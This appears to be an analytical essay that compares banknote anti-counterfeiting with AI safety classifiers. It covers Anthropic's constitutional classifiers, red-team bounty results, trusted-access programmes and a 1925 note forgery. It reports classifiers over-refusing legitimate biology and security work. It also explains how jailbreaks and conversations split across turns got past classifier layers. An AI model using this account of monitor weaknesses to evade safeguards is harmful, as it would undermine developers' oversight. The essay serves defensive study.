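# What the fight against counterfeit money teaches about defending AI safety classifiers

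## How banknotes are checked and how AI misuse is filtered

Central banks protect banknotes against counterfeiting with security features, such as a watermark or an ink that changes colour with the viewing angle, which let people, machines or laboratories tell a real note from a copy. Developers of AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run a comparable check using safety classifiers. These are trained models that scan requests, answers or a model's internal activity and flag content judged dangerous, such as working instructions for a chemical weapon. Counterfeiters and people trying to misuse AI both study these checks and adapt to them. Issuers of paper money have faced this problem for two centuries, compared with a few years for developers of safety classifiers.

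### Making a false note and passing it

A counterfeiter has to make notes and then pass them, which means getting someone to accept them for cash, goods or services. The counterfeiter earns nothing from a note until it passes. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), a study for the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing, describes the process as a flow. Notes leave the printer, wait in a stockpile (a warehouse, or a pocket), enter circulation at the first successful pass, and then change hands until somebody recognises them as counterfeit. Whoever holds the note at that moment bears the loss. Official statistics class counterfeits as "passed" if they entered circulation before discovery and "seized" if police confiscated them first.

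The study's committee used a small model to compare defences against making counterfeit notes with defences against passing them. One hypothetical security feature is easy to imitate but easy to spot, so it deters 10% of attempts to make notes and 90% of attempts to pass them. Another has the two figures swapped. In the model, the first feature leaves only a third as much false money in circulation as the second, because a note that gets past one shopkeeper faces the same good check at the next till. The committee made up the numbers for illustration and warned against basing policy on an unvalidated model. The argument is still a reason to care about the verification rate (the chance that a person or device checking a counterfeit notices it) at least as much as about the difficulty of printing.

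That chance depends heavily on who inspects the note. The textbook chapter *Security Printing and Seals* describes the industry's three levels of inspection. Primary inspection is done by an untrained person, such as a shopper or a new cashier. Such people often have a motive not to look closely, since anyone who becomes sure that a note is false must either report it or knowingly cheat the next person. The National Research Council points out that in the United States, a person who reports a false note surrenders it without compensation and may have to answer questions from the police. Secondary inspection is done in the field by a competent and motivated person, such as an experienced bank teller, perhaps with an ultraviolet lamp or a chemical pen, equipment that serious counterfeiters understand completely. Tertiary inspection happens in the laboratory of the manufacturer or the issuing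 bank, where the experts who designed the note are on hand. A forgery usually survives primary inspection and almost never survives a competent laboratory, so for most printed documents the main contest is over whether it can pass secondary inspection. Banknotes are a partial exception, because their designers now also work on features the public can see and feel.

The trade grades security features in a similar way. According to Reconnaissance's *Level 1, 2, 3 and 4 security features*, a short trade reference, the European Central Bank devised the scheme. Anyone can check public features (level 1) unaided. Machine features (level 2) need a common device, such as a cashier's lamp or the sensor in a vending machine. Central-bank features (level 3) are covert. They are usually rare chemicals that only the sensors in high-speed sorting machines can identify. Level 4 covers forensic examination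 by central banks and police.

Any of these checks can produce false positives and false negatives. A false positive flags a legitimate item, as when a ticket machine keeps rejecting a good note. A false negative lets a bad item through. How much each kind of error matters depends on the base rate, the share of checked items that are bad. For money, the base rate is tiny. The National Research Council cites an estimate of five counterfeits per million US notes in circulation in 2002, so nearly every note a cashier checks is real.

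### Who the counterfeiters are

The study sorts counterfeiters into five classes by their tools and methods. The primitive counterfeiter alters notes by hand, and attentive cashiers easily catch the result. The opportunist is typically a young adult, with a median age of perhaps 18, who prints a few notes at a time on home or office equipment and spends them in person. The petty criminal has the same equipment but intends to continue, so he buys better materials and trades techniques online. The professional criminal knows printing, often belongs to a larger gang, and produces notes in bulk for distribution through criminal networks. The state-sponsored counterfeiter reproduces the government's own processes, including the paper and the engraved plates, and may want to damage confidence in a currency as well as to profit. The US government has said it suspects North Korea of involvement in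 this kind of counterfeiting.

The US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting of the dollar, gave the committee its figures for fiscal 2005. Grouped by class, in millions of dollars, they come to this:

| Class of counterfeiter | Passed in the US | Seized in the US | Passed abroad | Seized abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist and petty criminal | 31.3 | 6.7 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| Professional criminal | 23.5 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 19.2 |
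| State-sponsored | 1.4 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Total | 56.2 | 14.7 | 4.8 | 20.3 |

The Secret Service data group opportunists with petty criminals, and primitive counterfeiters produced too little to appear. People with ordinary office equipment accounted for about half of the false money passed but only a fifth of what the police seized, because they keep no stockpile. For professionals abroad, the amount seized was over twenty times the amount passed. The committee judged that the security features of the day did little to deter professionals or states, and that police work, which is most effective against large stockpiles, made up for this.

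These amounts cover only notes that somebody recognised as counterfeit. The Secret Service estimated that up to five times as much counterfeit currency was in circulation as it recovered each year. Crude notes are easier to spot than good ones, so the amateurs' true share was probably somewhat lower than the table shows.

For most of its history, counterfeiting took an engraver's skill and a good deal of capital, so amateurs mattered little. The advantage shifted between forgers and issuers as printing technology changed. According to *Security Printing and Seals*, photography (1839) helped forgers, and colour printing and steel etching helped issuers in the 1850s. Much later, colour copiers and cheap scanners put forgers ahead again, and issuers responded with holograms and other optically variable features, which a flat scan cannot capture because their appearance shifts as the note tilts.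 Issuers gained a great deal of ground over the whole period. The National Research Council repeats an estimate that between a third and a half of the currency in circulation during the American Civil War was counterfeit. But the new machines also made counterfeiting possible for amateurs. Digital equipment produced less than 1% of the counterfeits detected in the United States in 1995 and 54% in 2005.

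### How a developer filters misuse

A language model learns from a very large body of text to produce more text, and its developer then trains it to answer requests. Some of what it can produce is dangerous, so developers add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, divides these into model-level and system-level safeguards. Model-level safeguards change the model itself, chiefly by training it to refuse. System-level safeguards monitor, filter or restrict the model's inputs and outputs. Safety classifiers are mostly system-level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), written before the release of the company's model GPT-6 Astra, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection, which works outside the live conversation. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes monitors that block a suspicious response and trigger an automated review,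 followed by human review if needed, which can lead to the account being suspended.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks work on one request and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak works on most dangerous requests in a domain. Developers fear universal jailbreaks most because of uplift, the capability an attacker gains beyond what other available tools already give. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs many detailed answers and cannot tell which are wrong. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a novice needs a jailbreak that works reliably across the whole subject.

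Their paper, from the AI company Anthropic, is also the clearest public account of how to build a safety classifier. The method starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for what kinds of content the classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry or the properties of household chemicals, but not of how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals. The permitted topics matter as much as the prohibited ones because they teach the classifier what not to block. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software turns these synthetic examples into many more by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.

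More examples come from automated red-teaming, in which a language model makes authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard so that developers can measure and repair it. Finally, the developers fine-tune another language model on all the labelled examples and a set of innocent requests until it can sort new material by itself. When the threat changes, they edit the rules and generate new examples.

An input classifier reads the request before an answer reaches the user, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. A system can use either or both. In Sharma and colleagues' design, the output classifier scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, updating the score after every token (a word or piece of a word). The system cuts the answer off once the score crosses a threshold. To train the classifier, the developers labeled every partial answer according to whether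 the complete answer was harmful. As training went on, they shifted from training on the score at each token to training on the highest score so far, because the system cannot take back a decision to stop.

Input and output classifiers can each catch attacks that the other misses. An output classifier checks what the model produced, so it can catch a harmful answer even when the request looked innocent. It can miss an answer written in a private code, so the input classifier is also trained to block requests that try to set one up. On a sample of prompts from human red-teamers, 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with refusal training alone, 2% when an input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

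Other developers have adopted or varied the approach. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a constitutional classifier whose weights anyone can download, and describes external safety classifiers as an important part of practical deployment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the developer's written policy as input each time it classifies a message, instead of being trained on labelled examples of a fixed policy. Policy changes therefore take effect at once. A newer Anthropic design, described in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, first checks the model's internal activity, which takes little compute.

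### The first results, in 2025

Anthropic published its first figures in February 2025, and models and classifiers have both changed since. Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to draw answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Some 183 people together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. Refusing that many requests makes it easier to block harmful ones, just as a cashier who turned away nearly half of all customers would catch many forgeries.

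The second version was meant to be usable, with a much longer list of permitted topics and smaller classifiers. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, in which the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, too small a difference to tell from chance, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. In the paper, the extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, where one would expect the system to make its mistakes.

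A fixed set of prompts, however, doesn't show how a defence holds up against adaptive attackers, who observe how it responds and change their attacks accordingly. Anthropic tested this by putting a guarded model online for a week and inviting the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. None of the 339 participants got through all eight in the first five days, but four did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In some respects the demonstration was easier than real misuse. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the recipe to find out, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. The demonstration was still more informative than the fixed set of prompts, because the attackers had time to learn.

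OpenAI now makes the same distinction in its testing. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two evaluations of the model without its classifiers. One uses a fixed set of hostile prompts, and the other uses attackers that read each reply and adjust over several turns. In the second evaluation, an attacker gets a limited number of attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them.

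### What the comparison rests on

Someone who wants to misuse a model is in much the same position as a counterfeiter. They have to devise a prompt that works, then get it past the checks many times. OpenAI expects that a person pursuing a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help across several steps, and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to wear them down. The range of opponents is also similar, since the company's threat models cover lone individuals, non-state groups and state programmes. In both fields, the checker has to decide quickly about items that are nearly all legitimate.

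Others have looked to older security fields for the same reason. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares training models to refuse with the long contest over software vulnerabilities. It argues that defenders cannot stay ahead while a new attack takes far less effort than a new defence, and predicts that attackers will keep winning until a different kind of defence is developed. Test results support the pessimistic part of this argument. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. But on requests about biological misuse, one of two leading systems released six months apart took about forty times as much expert effort to break as the other, so the effort an attack requires can change. Currency is worth studying because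 the balance of effort shifted a long way in the defender's favour and, on the whole, has stayed there.

The comparison would fail if a classifier had nothing definite to detect. A banknote either came from the issuing bank or did not, whatever the person holding it intends. Many requests to a language model are dual use, meaning that two people can send the same words, one for a legitimate purpose and the other for a harmful one. The content alone does not settle whether to allow such requests, so examining it more closely, as one would a banknote, may not help much.

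The analogy is also weak because jailbreaks are easier to copy than banknotes. A counterfeiter needs paper and ink for every false note and risks being caught when spending it. A jailbreak is text, so once someone has found it, others can reuse it with almost no effort. Sharma and colleagues give a rough model of an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process, the rate their most successful red-teamer achieved. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak the steps are not independent, because a prompt that works on the first step also works on the rest. Defences that make each attempt take money or effort therefore carry over only as far as attackers must spend it again each time, for example on a new account or a search for a new prompt.

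The harms also differ in size. A counterfeit note costs its last holder the face value, and a country can tolerate a few per million. An AI developer can likewise focus on reducing the rate at which harmful answers get past the filter, provided a dangerous project takes dozens of useful answers. If one answer is enough, a filter that misses as much as a good currency's defences do would be inadequate.

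## Why a banknote is easier to authenticate than a request

A central bank decides what a genuine note looks like, so it can build in features that are cheap to produce in a run of millions and expensive to copy in a run of a few hundred. *Security Printing and Seals* gives several examples, including intaglio printing, in which a press forces ink onto the paper from an engraved plate and leaves a raised line that people can feel. Other presses print both sides of the sheet at once, so a pattern split between the front and back lines up exactly when someone holds the note to the light. People in the trade believe cheap colour equipment has trouble reproducing this alignment.

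A proposal from Sandia, a US national laboratory, would go further. The papermaker would scatter optical fibres at random through each sheet. The printer would record the pattern they form, sign it digitally and print the result on the sheet as a barcode. Only the holder of a secret key can create the signature, but anyone can check it. A forger would have to steal the key or reproduce a random arrangement of fibres.

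Nobody can add a watermark to a legitimate request. The developer designs the model and the classifier, but users, both legitimate and malicious, write the requests that the classifier must tell apart.

### Matching a design and recognising a harm

A cashier or a sorting machine has to decide whether a note matches a known design. This requires a good description of the real note but no knowledge of forgeries. The check will catch even a forgery made by a new method if the copy differs from the design in a feature the check covers. The right answer is also fixed before anyone looks, because the bank either issued the note or did not.

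A safety classifier has to decide whether text belongs to a class of harms that nobody can list in full. It generalises from its training examples, so a dangerous request that resembles none of them may get through. It also cannot check a request against a description of legitimate requests, since these have little in common except that they are not harmful.

More examples would help with unfamiliar harms, but they cannot settle dual-use requests. Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same request for help breaking into a computer system, and 990 of them have the owner's permission to test it. A classifier that reads only the text must treat all 1,000 alike, so it must either allow the ten attackers' requests or block the 990 testers' requests. In general, if a fraction *p* of the people who send a given text mean harm, any rule based on the text alone will be wrong at least as often as the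 smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. To do better, the classifier needs information about the sender. For banknotes, the minimum error rate is normally close to zero, because hardly any forger can make a copy that matches a real note in every property a laboratory can measure.

Biology has many such requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Researchers developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. People who want to cause harm can exploit this ambiguity by presenting dangerous work as ordinary research.

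Anthropic's repairs to its biology classifier illustrate the limit. Claude Fable 5, a general-use model, came out in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. The company then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to include detailed exemptions for harmless uses and retraining it, and announced the new version in August. In Anthropic's tests, the new version removed about 85% of the biology blocks, mostly on everyday questions about health and schoolwork. The model still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable one, so professional biologists could not yet use it for their research. The new classifier was much better at separating harmless questions from dual-use ones, but it was not designed to distinguish a vaccine researcher from a weapon maker.

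### Four categories of cybersecurity request

Computer security has the same difficulty, and Anthropic has published a detailed policy on where Fable 5's classifiers should draw the line. It sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, removal of stolen data, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
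| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, escaping from a virtual machine, finding flaws that other models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

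Even the prohibited category depends on more than the text of a request. Anthropic acknowledges that every security capability is dual use to some degree, and that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, such as ways of evading detection. It blocks these techniques because they help attackers far more than defenders and appear often in real attacks. The company has decided to accept that legitimate security teams who ask for them will be refused.

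In the high-risk category, the boundary depends most on who is asking. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Like attackers, testers write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), gain higher privileges and move from one machine to the next. For Anthropic, the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The request may not state either fact, and if it does, the sender may have made it up.

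Identity matters less for low-risk requests because the help is less useful to an attacker. It hardly matters for benign requests, although they can look much like prohibited ones. For example, two users can paste in the same malware, one asking for help taking it apart, which is benign, and the other asking for help debugging it, which is prohibited. The classifier can at least use the difference between the two tasks.

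The line between high-risk and low-risk requests also moves over time. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and to be more lenient about flaws those models can find. The same request can therefore go from high risk to low risk when a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic illustrates this dependence with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else would have been severe. Today the same output would not help an attacker, because every scanner detects the flaw. A bank may withdraw an old note, but whether it issued the note does not depend on what other printers can do.

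### Checking the user instead of the text

If a developer cannot tell from the text who is asking, it can verify the user separately. Trusted-access programmes vet people or organisations and then give them a model with weaker safeguards. These programmes are the closest thing in AI to a banknote's security features, because the developer designs the credential and can make it hard to copy. But the credential authenticates the user, not the request, which remains as ambiguous as before.

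Anthropic released Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, both are the same underlying model, and Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. It went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current arrangement, in which security teams and life scientists apply through separate verification programmes. OpenAI runs a cybersecurity programme called Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks, and OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms of a third scheme. The published requirements differ a good deal in detail:

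| Programme | What the developer verifies | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Vetted organisations; the product page gives no criteria | Mythos models and advanced cyber capabilities on other Claude models |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Life science professionals; the product page gives no criteria | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards |
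| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | For individuals: identity, age and a secure account | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations, through a separate approval with stronger verification | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on the newest general models |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution | General models for approved biology work |

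What a user can get depends heavily on their access tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chains of exploits or ways around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, which removed the outer filters but not the model's own training to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work and offers only through Red access, completed 95.0%.

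None of these checks shows what a particular request is for. OpenAI lets customers use Daybreak only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and forbids them to resell access or build it into products for others. It relies on customers to follow these terms, with monitoring and the remaining safeguards as backup. According to its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI may still block an approved user's request if it looks abusive or too ambiguous.

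Verification therefore reduces the share of attackers among the people who send a dual-use request, but doesn't exclude them all. Suppose that in the earlier example it admits all 990 legitimate testers and one of the ten attackers. Allowing the request now produces one error instead of ten. But that attacker now has a model that helps with nearly everything, so the benefit of verification depends on how much harm they can do compared with ten attackers who face ordinary safeguards.

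Checks on people also produce errors. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew access from the affected Blue accounts and told their owners to apply again. Independent researchers cannot apply for Red access, even for honest work, and Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. Some facts about a user are hard to establish quickly. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

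### The Portuguese banknote crisis of 1925

A credential is only as good as the authority behind it. Artur Alves Reis showed this in Portugal when he obtained real banknotes by forging the permission to print them. *The Effects of the 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis* (Wigan, 2004) traces the scheme to 1924, when Reis was in prison for embezzlement and illicit arms dealing. He studied the Bank of Portugal, a private company that issued the country's notes, and found two weaknesses. The Bank sometimes ordered notes in secret and left them out of its books, as a former prime minister had revealed, and it had no department responsible for preventing duplicate serial numbers.

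Waterlow and Sons, a London security printer, held the plates for the Bank's 500-escudo note. In December 1924 Karel Marang, an associate of Reis, went to the firm with forged contracts typed on the stamped paper the Portuguese government used for official business. The contracts appeared to authorize Reis to order notes for a loan to Angola, then a Portuguese colony. Reis claimed that the Bank's directors were bitterly divided over the loan, so everything had to stay secret and pass through him alone.

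Waterlow did write to the Bank's governor for permission. But according to Spink's *The Portuguese Banknote Case*, the firm's chairman, Sir William Waterlow, accepted Marang's offer to take charge of the letter. Another conspirator was supposed to bring it to Henry Romer, the firm's representative in Lisbon, for delivery to the Bank, but never called on him. Reis forged the governor's reply. Romer wrote to Sir William several times objecting to the plan, but the firm printed the notes anyway.

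The right printer made these notes from the right plates, but the Bank of Portugal never ordered them. Almost no forgery survives inspection by the issuer, yet when a suspicious bank manager sent one of these notes to the Bank, it replied that the note was perfectly good.

The conspirators spent 200,000 notes, worth about £1 million. Wigan calculates that these added 5.9% to Portugal's high-powered money (cash in circulation plus banks' reserves at the central bank) and equalled 0.88% of the country's annual output. Reis founded his own bank and began buying shares in the Bank of Portugal, the only institution that could start proceedings against counterfeiters of its notes. By early November 1925, he controlled 10,000 of the 45,000 voting shares he needed.

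Later that month the newspaper *O Século* began to ask how Reis's bank could make enormous loans without needing deposits. The articles prompted a counterfeiting expert to investigate. The notes looked entirely genuine, but he found that their serial numbers duplicated those of other notes. The Bank of Portugal's board could hardly tell the good notes from the bad, so it recalled every 500-escudo note.

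A banknote's physical features show how it was made. People infer from them that the central bank authorised it, but this inference holds only while nobody else can order notes from the printer. Even when it fails, there is still a true answer to whether the bank issued the note. In this case the answer was in the Bank's records, and examining the paper could not have revealed it.

### Forged, stolen and misused credentials

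Someone who gains a trusted-access account by deceit is like Reis, who used forged papers to get genuine banknotes from Waterlow's. They get the real model's answers to every kind of request that the tier covers. A universal jailbreak offers something similar, but its finder has to defeat the classifier, and a developer who discovers the jailbreak can train against it. Requests from a fraudulently obtained account can look exactly like those of a legitimate customer.

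Waterlow's mistake was to verify Reis's authority through Reis's own associates. An AI developer can make the same mistake by calling a telephone number the applicant supplied or accepting a letter the applicant forwarded. OpenAI requires biology applicants to have a verifiable affiliation and the authority to apply for their organisation. This requirement would stop someone like Reis if OpenAI confirmed both with the institution, using contact details it found itself. If an applicant asks for secrecy, the company should insist more firmly on this check, because secrecy excluded the people who could have exposed Reis.

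Theft of a genuine account needs a different defence. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants must pass a government ID check and sign in with a hardware-backed passkey. The passkey's secret key stays on a physical device and its owner cannot copy it, so a thief cannot log in with a stolen password alone. The thief would have to take the device or hijack a session the owner had already opened. Like a banknote's security features, the passkey is cheap to issue and hard to duplicate. It does not protect against an applicant who lied to get the account, because that applicant receives a genuine passkey.

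It also cannot prevent misuse by the rightful owner. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development. Scientists can show a verifier a real name, post and laboratory. To address this risk, OpenAI's biology terms require the customer institution to attest that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders and a named person who oversees access. The institution must also report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. A dishonest institution could make the same promises.

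Records finally exposed the Portuguese notes, and they may be the best way to find a bad credential that passed every earlier check. A developer could look for an account used from two distant places at once, or a hospital's account used to ask about power stations. This requires keeping the conversations or at least examining them as they pass. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days for safety monitoring. But some customers in its cyber programme already had agreements that it would retain no data, and eligible ones can keep them for Mythos 5.2 until a new system can run the monitoring inside the customer's own infrastructure. Until then, some of the users subject to the weakest safeguards also leave the least evidence to review. OpenAI is stricter with GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted security model, and requires organisations without data retention to set up a separate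 form of safety processing before using it.

The two fields also differ in who pays for a mistake. The Bank of Portugal sued Waterlow, and in 1932 the House of Lords awarded it £610,392. Under OpenAI's biology terms, most customers must cover the company's liabilities to third parties if someone uses their credentials in breach of the rules. This gives an honest university a reason to guard its access, but an impostor's promise to pay is worth very little.

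A developer that identifies a bad account can close it and leave the others alone, whereas the Bank of Portugal had to call in good notes along with the bad. But the Bank did get notes back, about 115,000 of them by 26 December 1925, while a developer cannot recall an answer that the user has already saved.

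## Layers of checks and what happens when one fails

The notes Reis ordered passed every physical check because the Bank of Portugal's own printer printed them. Most counterfeiters have no access to an official printer and must reproduce each feature separately. Issuers make this harder by combining features that require different skills, materials and machines.

### Many features on one note

Raised printing requires an engraver's skill. The papermaker has to form the watermark at the mill by varying the thickness of the sheet, which also has a metal thread running through it. Colour-shifting ink requires knowledge of chemistry and a source of supply. The National Research Council notes that professional counterfeiters often commit further crimes to get controlled inks and paper. Polymer notes use a plastic sheet with a transparent window. A forger also has to discover hidden features, such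 as magnetic or infrared inks, before copying them.

A gang that masters one of these trades may know nothing about the others. Ross Anderson's *Security Printing and Seals* therefore calls it imprudent to rely on a single technology, because with several, if one feature becomes easy to copy, a completely different one remains. It gives several British examples of people trusting one feature too much.

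In the 1990s, British notes had a window thread, a metal strip about a millimetre wide that ran through the paper and came to the surface every 8 millimetres. It looked like a dotted line in ordinary light and a solid line when the note was held up to a lamp. Designers thought it would be hard to duplicate. A criminal gang found a cheap way to imitate both effects, which were what people looked for, without copying the mill's process or putting a strip inside the paper. The gang forged tens of millions of pounds' worth of notes over several years.

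The second example is a hologram of Shakespeare that appeared on British bank cards in 1988. Anderson visited the factory on behalf of a bank. The makers told him proudly that they had given spare plates to a large rival, as a second source of supply, and that the rival still could not produce acceptable foils. The rival's failure showed only that one firm could not make them in 1988. Seven years later, Anderson bought a similar, larger Shakespeare hologram at a flea market in Singapore. By then a police expert estimated that more than 100 forgers in China could make passable copies.

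Britain's polymer £5 and £10 notes followed in 2016 and 2017. The public heard that they were unforgeable, but by 2018 people were getting advice on how to spot forgeries. One victim noticed that Big Ben was missing, the Queen's face was coming off and the strips that should have been silver were green. Later that year criminals passed plastic £20 notes, although the real plastic £20 was not due until 2020. Anyone who took plastic as proof that a note was real would have accepted them.

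These forgeries all had a flaw that another check could reveal. The "supernote", a counterfeit $100 bill made by state-sponsored counterfeiters, has far fewer flaws. These counterfeiters copy the government's own processes. According to the National Research Council, some even mix their own special inks, and they may add secret marks to tell their own notes from real ones. Supernotes duplicate nearly all the security features and would fool most cash handlers and some machines. The Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Secret Service can still identify them, presumably by properties that the forgers did not know about or could not match.

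A cashier who only glances at the portrait gets no benefit from a note's other layers of security. AI developers have an advantage because they can run every layer on every request if they are willing to pay for the computing.

### When two checks miss the same item

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of forgeries. If their misses are independent, a forgery that gets past the first check is no more likely than any other to get past the second, so only 1% (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. This reduction is why people use defence in depth, the practice of having several protections so that safety survives the failure of one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) favours it over relying on a single technique, because no AI safety technique is dependable enough alone. The paper illustrates it with the Swiss cheese model of accident prevention, in which each protection is a slice with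 holes and an accident happens only if the holes line up.

Now suppose that half of each check's misses come from a shared cause that always defeats both checks. Both then miss 5% of all forgeries because of that cause. Among the other 95%, each check misses about 5.3%, which brings its total to 10%, and both miss about 0.3%. The joint miss rate is therefore about 5.3%, more than five times the rate for independent checks. In general, if each check misses a fraction *p* and a share *β* of those misses has a common cause, the joint miss rate is *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)² / (1 − *βp*).

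A third check of the same kind would reduce the joint miss rate from 1% to 0.1% if all three were independent. With the shared cause, the rate would only fall from 5.3% to 5.0%, because the third check would also miss the shared 5%. Making the two existing checks less alike would help much more. If the common cause produced a tenth of each check's misses instead of half, the two checks together would miss 1.8%.

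It is easy to find causes that make several checks at a till fail together. Amateur counterfeiters like to pass fake notes in dark, noisy nightclubs, where a cashier can hardly see the watermark, the thread or the colour of the ink. Those three features are very different, but all need light. Raised printing still works there because the cashier can feel it.

### How Constitutional Classifiers++ combines its layers

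The classifiers Anthropic described in 2025 shared a weakness of this sort. One checked the request and the other checked the answer, and attackers learned to arrange a conversation so that neither the request nor the answer looked harmful alone. In January 2026 Sharma and colleagues, with Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei now as lead authors, published a replacement called Constitutional Classifiers++. They developed the design in stages and had outsiders attack it during most stages.

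The first change was an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then judges each new batch of tokens in the answer in light of that request. The old pair of classifiers checked the request and the answer separately. This was like inspecting the front and back of a note separately, which would not show whether the two halves of a see-through pattern line up. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing than the old pair because a larger model now had to read the answers.

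To compare the designs, the team offered bounties for jailbreaks that got a model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They recorded a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack got more than five answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. But with only two found against the new design, a difference at least this large in its favour would turn up about one time in four even if the two designs were equally robust.

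The second change was a two-stage cascade to reduce computing. A small classifier screened everything and passed about 10% of the traffic to a second classifier roughly three times its size. Because the first stage only escalated conversations and never refused them, it could flag conversations on weaker evidence. This design used less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's computing, mostly because of a newer underlying model and better engineering. Red-teamers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries.

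A harmful conversation that the first stage of a cascade passes never reaches the second, just as a forgery that a bank teller accepts never reaches the laboratory. The stages' miss rates therefore don't multiply, as they can for two features on a note. If each stage independently missed 10%, the cascade would miss 19%. The second stage mainly prevents false positives. To limit misses, the first stage must escalate very readily, and the team chose a threshold that caught the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming.

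The third change replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while choosing each token. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For Google's Gemma 3 27B model, the paper estimates about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe that reads every layer, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

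Such a simple detector needed careful training. A single token can cause a misleading spike in the probe's score, so the team averaged the score over 16 consecutive tokens. The training labels also applied to whole conversations, and many harmful conversations begin innocently. Training the probe to score every token in them as harmful would also raise its scores for innocent openings, so the team gave most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe nearly matched the larger of the two separate classifiers, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

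In the final system, the probe scores every conversation and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a separate exchange classifier. The system then takes a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier, and blocks the answer if the result is too high. Averaging lets strong evidence of harm from one detector outweigh weak evidence of safety from the other. It also separates harmful from harmless conversations more accurately, so the developers can lower the blocking threshold without refusing more innocent users.

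In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts against the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. No jailbreak got the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail.

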